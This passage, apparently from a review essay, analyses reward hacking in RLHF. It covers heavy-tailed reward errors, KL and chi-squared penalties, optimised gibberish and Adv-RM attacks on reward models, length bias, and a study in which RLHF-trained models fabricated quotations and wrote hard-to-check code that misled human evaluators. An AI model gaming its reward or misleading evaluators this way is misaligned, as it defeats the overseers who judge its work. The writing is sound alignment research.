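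Real errors are probably not independent of quality, and without independence light tails guarantee much less. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get exactly the right score. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses with lucky errors, so raising the threshold never lifts average quality far. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, but the example still works.)

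Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when quality and error are jointly normal and correlated. With both averaging zero, the average quality of responses scoring above a high threshold m is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\varepsilon)}\; m$$

They show that quality keeps rising with the score if quality varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, quality can fall as the score rises. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less quality. Normally distributed errors can therefore produce a decline if the largest ones tend to fall on bad responses.

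They also give a heavy-tailed example in which quality drops to its minimum. If the chance of an error above t is proportional to t⁻ᵏ, average quality falls in proportion to m⁻ᵏ. A lighter tail (larger k) makes the decline faster in this example because large errors are linked to poor responses, and more strongly when k is larger.

Kwa and colleagues also favor dependence between errors and true quality as the explanation for the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that were independent of true quality would not make quality fall. They add that OpenAI's reward models might still have had heavy-tailed errors, since nobody outside the company could check.

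### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems show that bad policies with little drift exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In the t⁻³ example, only one reference response in a billion scores above 1,000. If a run drew two million responses from the reference policy, as many as Ziegler and colleagues' runs scored, it would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including one that high. As with gibberish, training could probably reach such responses only through a series of less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case quality might grow too.

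They are more worried about runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Suppose most of a policy's reward already comes from rare extreme responses. To make these more extreme without exceeding the target, the policy has to produce them less often or give up some quality elsewhere. Giving up quality reduces its reward less than producing them less often would. This is an argument about incentives in a simple model, and they don't prove that it describes real training.

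In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues deliberately made the reward error easy to exploit. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, whose scores they treated as true quality, and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Every additional "the" raised the score, so training could improve it step by step without having to find a rare string. The program adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end they were full of it, and the proxy reward had passed a billion. The paper doesn't report the final KL divergence, so the policy may have drifted far from the original model despite the penalty, rather than found a way to score highly with little drift. Kwa and colleagues note that capping individual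 rewards would have prevented the result.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens with each. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Meta's Llama 2 chat model, and those scores looked normal. The Llama 2 test is more relevant because no developer would use random tokens as a reference policy.

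Sampling rarely turns up extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored about 2.6 points above the average response, but the Llama model's probability of writing it was e^−1340. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.026 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model. That is more than 500 nats per point, whereas in a heavy-tailed distribution the KL divergence needed per point eventually falls towards zero.

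These results suggest that ordinary reward models do not fail in the way the theorem describes, but they do not rule it out. A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about events much rarer than 1 in 16,000. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings and maximised the score alone, without favouring strings that the reference policy might plausibly write. Both reward models are also old and small by current standards.

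The tests measured total reward because nobody can observe the error separately. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed total strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since otherwise equally extreme differences in quality would have to cancel the large errors. A model that reads a limited number of tokens has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. For the recipe to work at a threshold of 1,000, some responses must score above 1,000.

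Later measurements agree for ordinary text. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small Llama model generate 5,000 completions for each of two unfinished answers to a competition mathematics problem. They scored the completions with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, and the upper tails of the scores closely fitted a normal curve. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail for each prompt, but they rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the top. Their "heavy tails" are therefore not evidence about the rare extremes in the theorem.

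*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements go wrong. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, a small disturbance to a language model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller. The scores looked heavy-tailed even without the disturbance because they were probabilities piling up near 1, and the heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted them to log-odds. For one language model, the same piling up had made the most extreme part of the tail look too light. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a standard statistical model of the tail or check that their estimates were stable. Toxicity scores aren't reward errors, so this is a reason for caution rather than evidence that the reward models have heavy tails.

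In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by sending it token numbers directly, without the prompt. Such attacks can find nonsense that scores extremely well. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and the scores from a second reward model rose and then fell. A tail heavier than normal isn't necessarily heavy in the technical sense, since an exponential distribution also has a heavier tail than a normal one but isn't heavy-tailed. But the result shows that a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on sampled text and less so on text that an optimiser has pushed far from ordinary language.

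### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to limit the score of every response. If scores can differ by at most R, then standard inequalities give

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r] \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

With R = 10, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can gain at most 0.12 points, compared with 15 in the unbounded example. When the reward is bounded, the gain must approach zero as the KL divergence does.

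The limit has to apply to individual scores, not to their average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that passes the average reward through a function with an upper limit, then subtracts the KL penalty. If the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can push the average close to the limit with a few extreme responses and hardly any drift. Improving anything else would then barely raise the objective.

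Bounding scores can also introduce errors. A trading program that gets the same reward for a large profit and an enormous one has no incentive to distinguish between them, and the same is true of losses. This seems a smaller problem for chatbots, since it is hard to think of an answer whose quality really is a thousand standard deviations above average.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to change the penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

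$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)}\right] - 1 = \sum_y \mathrm{ref}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)} - 1\right)^2$$

In the t⁻³ example with a threshold of 1,000, the policy makes extreme responses 10 million times more likely. The KL penalty uses only the logarithm of that ratio, about 16 nats for each extreme response. Chi-squared uses the full ratio, and because 1 per cent of responses are extreme, the divergence is about 100,000. Raising the threshold lowers the policy's KL divergence but increases its chi-squared divergence, which reaches about 100,000,000 at a threshold of a million.

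The guarantee for chi-squared follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the sum of a product by the sizes of its two factors. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of scores under the reference policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu = \sum_y \mathrm{ref}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mathrm{ref}(y|x)} - 1\right)\big(r(x,y) - \mu\big) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

So the guarantee holds whenever the variance is finite, even if the tail is heavy. With a t⁻³ tail, σ is about 0.87, and any policy that gains 15 points must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The guarantee fails if the variance is infinite. With a t^−1.5 tail, the recipe with a threshold of a million would gain 30 points at a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1.

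The same inequality limits how much the average error can grow, and that gives a guarantee about quality. Laidlaw and colleagues state it using the correlation ρ between proxy reward and true quality under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

$$\text{quality gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If ρ is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, quality is certain to rise once the proxy reward has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. To use this result, developers need an estimate of ρ for true quality, and they can't get one from raters' judgements alone if the raters are sometimes fooled.

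Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar recommendation by studying reward models trained on limited data. Such a model may be accurate on average for the reference policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much larger its average error can be for the new policy's. They change one line of direct preference optimization to add a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy then makes no response more than 1 + R/β times likelier than under the reference policy, up to a constant factor. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). When R/β is 20, the two limits are about 21 and 485 million. Their guarantees assume bounded rewards, so they cover ordinary errors from limited data but not the heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

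In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a larger reward model was used to measure true quality. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the KL policy scored 16.81 and the chi-squared policy 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so on ordinary rewards the KL penalty gave nearly all the benefit of the chi-squared penalty.

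Zhang and colleagues compared the penalties on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserved the ranking of responses but exaggerated the extremes. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), it rose and levelled off. However, part of the benefit may have come from a stricter penalty, because they used a coefficient of 1 for every penalty and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL divergence.

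A fixed limit on Rényi divergence also provably bounds the reward for tails like e^(−√t). Subtracting the same divergence as a penalty is less reliable because the divergence contains a logarithm. With a t⁻³ tail, a policy that always scores above t has a Rényi divergence of 3 log t and an average score of 1.5t, so for large enough t the score outweighs the penalty whatever the coefficient. A plain chi-squared penalty avoids this problem because the same policy would have a divergence of about t³, which grows faster than the score.

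Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. With n = 1,000, it can't make a one-in-a-billion response appear 1 per cent of the time, and with the t⁻³ tail the best response scores 13.5 on average. This limits the proxy reward, but the simulations showed that quality can still fall as n grows.

### Rare extremes and fluent exploits

The policy in Kwa and colleagues' proof favours responses for their scores alone, so they need not be plausible or even readable, unlike fluent answers that mislead people. These responses are also so rare that the average KL divergence can stay low and not reveal them. Someone who read 100 responses from the policy with a threshold of 1,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none of the extreme ones. But a log of the highest scores would reveal them immediately, and a limit on individual scores would remove the incentive to produce them.

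A misleading answer can be common, score within the normal range and look fine to a reader. Limiting scores doesn't help if the misleading answer scores 3 and many good answers do too. Chi-squared penalties don't reliably help either. In the earlier example of three responses, the reference policy gave the misleading answer 10 per cent of the time and the gibberish with probability e^−1000. The chi-squared divergence is only 9 for a policy that always gives the misleading answer, but about e^972 for one that gives the gibberish once in a million responses. With a chi-squared coefficient of 0.1, the best policy would almost never write the gibberish, but it would give the misleading answer essentially every time.

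## Telling an adversarial example from persuasion

Neither a cap on scores nor a chi-squared penalty reliably stops a policy from giving a fluent answer that scores higher than it deserves. Developers who find such an answer need to know whether it exploits an error made only by the reward model or one that the raters also make. More comparisons from the same raters should help correct the reward model's own error, but they will reinforce a shared one.

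### Who overrates the response

We can distinguish an adversarial example from persuasion by asking whether the reward model scores the response above its true quality and whether human raters would overrate it.

| | Raters judge it correctly | Raters overrate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model overrates it** | Gibberish, or fluent jargon that raters see through | A confident falsehood that raters believe |
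| **Reward model doesn't overrate it** | A response that both judge correctly | Flattery that works on raters but not on the reward model |

Gibberish and fluent jargon are in the same cell because they fool only the reward model. Both are adversarial examples, although gibberish is much easier to recognise. The confident falsehood and the flattery are both persuasion, but training rewards only the falsehood.

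Highly ranked reward models can still overrate gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The model gave answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 an average score of 17.48 and optimised gibberish an average of 43.78. All 800 gibberish responses beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings averaged −3.42, so nonsense scored highly only when the attack had optimised it. The attack used no KL penalty, which would have counted heavily against such text.

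One way to study the fluent cases is to show people and reward models the same pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all five features, the reward models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was over 50 per cent, and the reward models favoured the altered answers much more often than people did, mostly because of the reward models' own error.

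The results for flattery were different. The reward model used in one part of the study chose the more flattering answer less often than people did, and it disagreed with them on 40.6 per cent of pairs, so in at least a fifth of the pairs people chose the flattering rewrite and the reward model did not. These pairs are the best candidates for persuasion that training wouldn't reward, but they don't prove that people overrated the rewrites, some of which may have been better in other ways. The participants were also reading flattery meant for somebody else, and it might work better on the person who asked the question.

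### A perfect copy of the rater

The loss that trains a reward model depends on which response the raters chose, not on whether they were right. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the rates at which raters actually choose. Suppose raters pick a persuasive wrong answer over a sound one 88 per cent of the time. A perfect reward model then scores the wrong answer about two points higher, and reducing its score would make the predictions worse.

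If a reward model predicts ratings perfectly, r = h for every response, so the excess score, r − q, equals h − q. Raters then overrate every response that the reward model overrates, and by the same amount. If a policy exploits such a reward model, it does so by persuading people. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, or any representation of a reader. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are better or because people are wrong about them.

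Real reward models are imperfect, but they can predict a rater's judgments about as well as another rater can. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on news summaries, it agreed with raters 66.5 per cent of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9 per cent of the time. Those figures are averages over ordinary summaries, and a policy in training can still find summaries on which the model predicts raters poorly. As reward models improve, though, persuasion should account for a larger share of the remaining exploits, even if it doesn't become more common.

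In an early example of an exploit that fooled the viewer, a simulated robot hand blocked the camera's view and only appeared to be grasping a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the experiments, in which a person compared pairs of short video clips. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a forum post about this kind of failure, explains that the evaluator saw the scene from only one angle.

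A person who saw the clip would have approved of it, so a reward model that scored it highly probably predicted that approval correctly. A more accurate reward model trained on the same video would have had the same problem. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Gao and colleagues cite the hand as an example of the gap between labels and intentions, which their experiments with a gold reward model leave out.

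### What a reader can and can't tell from the text

When gibberish gets a high score, any reader can tell that the reward model made the mistake. A researcher who finds a flaw in a high-scoring fluent response still doesn't know whether a rater in a hurry would have missed it. If the researcher finds no flaw, the response may be good, or the researcher may be making the same mistake as the raters.

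Some recent work searches automatically for features that reward models overvalue. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six potential exploits, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. All could make a response look more credible without making it better. They could easily impress a person too, but searching the reward model's scores can't show whether they do.

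*HARVE* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs. In each pair, the flawed response keeps the good one's length, structure and register but adds a single defect, such as an invented authority or polished writing that hides a factual error. The pairs are hard for reward models because they lack the usual surface clues. Human readers don't have those clues either, so a reward model that fails on a pair could be making its own error or reproducing a common human one.

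Better detectors of bad responses don't resolve this either, because we can know that a response is an exploit without knowing whether raters would fall for it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that the reward model scored about as highly, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, working from the text alone, gave the two groups averages of 0.78 and 0.34. A detector that used the reward model's internal representations did best, with 0.89 and 0.21. So the text contains useful evidence that a response is an exploit, and the reward model's internal representations contain more.

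### Tests, and where they fail

The most direct test is to show the response to raters who did not label the training data. If they reject it, the reward model wrongly predicted human approval, and the response is an adversarial example. If they approve, the response could be either good or merely persuasive, because new raters recruited in the same way are likely to have the same weaknesses as the original ones.

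Fresh raters can also be harder to fool than the original ones, which would make an exploit seem to originate in the reward model rather than in the original raters' judgments. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two responses used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4 per cent of the time. In their experiment, where the two versions differed mainly in jargon, people were less favourable to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is easier to notice in isolation. Raters who see through jargon in a careful experiment may still be impressed by it in ordinary work, where responses differ in many ways. A good test therefore has to show the response as raters would normally see it.

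To find out whether approval is deserved, researchers can give raters more time or information and see if they change their minds. The white lines gave raters such information about the robot hand. For a written answer, raters might get the source document, an expert's criticism or an hour to check the facts. If approval drops sharply, the first verdict was probably a mistake. If it doesn't, the answer may be good, or the raters may still have missed the error. Saunders and colleagues' evaluators had unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries. Extra information can also mislead raters, especially if it comes from the model that wrote the answer.

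Scoring a response with other reward models costs much less than having people judge it. If a response scores well on one reward model and badly on several others, the first is probably wrong. This check works best when the other models were trained on different data. The reward model in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) had a bias towards responses containing the word "AI", and scored them higher in 76.9 per cent of pairs. Four external reward models gave those responses lower average scores than the versions without the word, so they would have exposed the bias. A more robust training method doesn't replace independent data. Three reward models built with methods that are supposed to be robust had the same bias, and one scored the "AI" response higher 96.8 per cent of the time.

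Reward models trained on different comparisons can still share a bias if it comes from the language model they started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open reward models from five developers, all built on language models in the Gemma 2 or Llama 3 families. If a bias comes from people, even unrelated reward models should agree, because they all learned from raters who make the same mistake. Disagreement between reward models is therefore good evidence of an adversarial example, but agreement is weak evidence that a response is sound.

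### Training a policy to find the reward model's mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, based a search method called Adv-RM on this kind of disagreement. They define an adversarial example as a response that gets a high reward from the target reward model but is low in quality and unlike the model's training responses. A persuasive answer in an ordinary style doesn't meet the last condition, so the definition leaves out much of what matters here.

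Adv-RM trains a separate policy to produce such responses. Write r₁ for the score from the target and r₂ for the score from a second reward model, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy's reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda\, r_2 & \text{if } r_1 \text{ beats the starting policy's average}\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

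The constant C is large enough that the second case is always worse. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacking policy got the most reward for responses that the second reward model scored very low, provided that the target still scored them above average. Bukharin and colleagues then kept only the responses for which the two reward models' scores differed by an unusually large amount.

They attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge 50 pairs of responses for each method, without telling them which method had produced a response. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the attacking response above an ordinary one but the judges preferred the ordinary one. The table compares Adv-RM with training a policy on the target for much too long.

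| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Over-training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The Skywork reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. People rejected most of these responses and other reward models scored them differently, so by both tests the responses were adversarial examples rather than persuasion.

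Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks as training data. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, each with an ordinary response marked as the winner and the attacking response as the loser, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality didn't fall afterwards. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

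This is an improvement, but it can't remove errors that raters share. Suppose λ = 10 and both reward models overrate a persuasive answer, each giving it a score of 2. The attacking policy earns 2 − 20 = −18 for that answer. It earns 2 + 20 = 22 for a strange answer that scores 2 on the target model and −2 on the second. This drives the search away from persuasive answers and towards strange ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a response if all the reward models wrongly score it highly.

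Labelling is another obstacle, because no person judges the pairs that go into the new training data. Adv-RM marks the attacking response as the loser because strong disagreement between reward models usually means poor quality. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement correlated at −0.70 with quality on Adv-RM's own responses but only −0.05 on ordinary ones, so this shortcut works only for strange text. Asking ordinary raters about a persuasive answer wouldn't help either, since they would mark it as the winner. A second reward model trained on the judgements of better-informed people might expose some of these answers, but somebody would have to collect those judgements first.

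### Length as a worked case

Length is the best-studied bias of reward models, and it can be hard to tell how much of the error comes from the reward model and how much from the rater. When an edit improved a summary but also shortened it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. For all improving edits, the figures were 82.8 and 84.1 per cent. The gap between the reward model and people was therefore 13.8 points for edits that shortened the summary, compared with 1.3 points for all improving edits, and most of that difference is the reward model's own bias. But people also chose the shortened versions less often. They may have had a milder length bias, or some of the shorter versions may have lost something useful.

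Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length in *A Long Way to Go*. They grouped responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Increases within a band can't be due to length, so they attributed to length only the increase that came from responses moving into longer bands. They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and artificial labels for conversations (RLCD).

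| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Longer response wins in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for all but 2 per cent of the extra reward. That figure is uncertain because answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped, but a run with three times the KL coefficient gave a similar result, with 15 per cent of the gain not due to length. The stronger penalty cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens but hardly changed the length on the other two datasets, so a KL penalty isn't a dependable way to prevent padding.

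Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58, 58 and 63 per cent. The judges were OpenAI models that may have favoured length. But choosing the longest of eight responses did worse, even where those responses were longer. Training on the length formula without a KL penalty also did worse. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policies reached the target length by writing more descriptively. If so, some of the added length may have been useful to readers.

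The human labels contained only a slight preference for length. Raters chose the longer WebGPT answer 55.7 per cent of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy examples. The reward model had low confidence on most comparisons, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. Other human data also show a weak preference. In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that people tended to favour the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. A reward model that matched human preferences exactly would have rewarded extra length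 only up to a point.

So most of this bias came from the reward model exaggerating a small human preference. It is harder to say whether the human preference is itself a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, raters' preference for the trained policy's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 points but was still about 65 per cent.

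Developers have since tried to remove length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers, short correct answers and long correct ones. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, and picked the correct answer over a wrong one less often when the correct answer was long. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an admission of doubt.

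Removing one bias can also increase the use of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a KL penalty and a separate length penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Readers are probably better at noticing padding than unjustified confidence, so the length penalty may replace an error that raters could have caught with one they can't.

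Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. Their paper surveyed 30 published remedies, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared. Testers have to examine the responses a policy produces after training on the corrected reward. Tests with fresh raters should also use the new policy's responses as well as the old examples.

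### Whether careful approval is the best standard

All of this assumes that true quality is different from approval. One could object that nobody can observe true quality directly, and that any measurement of it is somebody's judgement. On this view, the approval of careful, informed raters is the best standard available, and anyone who claims they are all wrong needs a better judgement to support the claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues take a similar view when they treat the majority of their human judges as the standard for reward models. By that standard, if people prefer lists, a reward model should reward lists to the same degree.

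Stiennon and colleagues decided for themselves what made a good summary, but they doubted that researchers should set the standard for more complex tasks, where people disagree about what a model should do. They recommended that the people affected help define good behaviour. For matters of taste, and for many questions of usefulness, it is hard to see why anyone should overrule those people once they understand what they are choosing. If careful readers still prefer the longer answer, it is probably the better answer for them.

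The objection is weaker for questions of fact. A wrong drug dose is wrong even if every careful reader approves of it. If good conditions include checking the dose, then approval counts because the raters have found out the truth, so the standard depends partly on truth and not on approval alone. For difficult questions, nobody may know which conditions would be good enough.

Most reward models don't learn to predict careful approval, even if that is the right standard. Raters usually have limited time and information, so they approve some responses that they would reject after a proper check. Persuasion can then be defined as approval that raters would withdraw under better conditions, a definition that doesn't depend on a quality nobody can observe. Researchers can measure it directly on questions with known answers, and human studies of misleading answers have done so.

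## Experiments on whether trained models mislead people

Researchers who already know the right answers can measure undeserved approval by counting how often people accept wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares this rate before and after RLHF. After training, people accepted wrong answers at least one and a half times as often, although the models had hardly improved at their tasks. Other researchers later found that the training code had left out most of the text needed to answer one set of questions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed.

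### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, a model received a passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. The wrong option was the incorrect answer that received the most votes from those people. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

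Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had learned to imitate existing solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. The general one had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses.

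The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they first studied how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

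Wen and colleagues don't give a KL penalty coefficient or a KL divergence. They report only that they used PPO "following common RLHF practices" with the trlX software library. That library's PPO normally includes a KL penalty, so the policies were presumably trained with one.

The evaluators were better qualified than many raters. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after dropping 10 others who did badly in a training phase. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Evaluators on the reading task could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced the work. Three minutes is still very short for a 5,000-token passage,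 which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

### More approval without more correct answers

Evaluators judged each policy on 250 questions or problems. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
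|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points on the reading task with the general reward. Evaluators were wrong more than half the time, worse than chance, when judging the policy trained with the task-specific reward.

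For the general reward, the changes in approval, error and correctness are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Let W be the change in the share of all answers that were wrong and approved, and R the change in the share that were right and approved. Approval rises by R + W. Errors consist of approved wrong answers and rejected right ones, and the share of rejected right answers changes by −1.8 − R. So

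$$R + W = 9.4, \qquad W - 1.8 - R = 7.4$$

which gives W = 9.3 and R = 0.1. Nearly all the additional approval went to wrong answers.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's work, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also tried at least as hard on the trained model's work. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

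### How the wrong answers won approval

The starting model for the reading task already invented evidence, but badly. Its quotations were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the model defended one answer throughout, and its evidence looked better.

One question was about what would happen if money moved towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The starting model's argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more funds, was a vague one about lower costs. The trained model gave the same answer but supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including one about a study that put the benefit to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics, which concern national economies rather than publishers' income, as fabricated. The evaluator accepted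 the wrong answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

Other arguments relied on real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, or contained a hidden faulty step in a chain of cause and effect. All of this is ordinary English, and much of it resembles what the starting model already wrote, so a KL penalty discourages this kind of change least.

The trained model's programs were harder to check than the starting model's. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on tests instead. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the starting model's program failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed four in a row and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it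 passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit human-written tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and people mostly write easy tests, so a program that passed the training tests would often pass human-written ones too.

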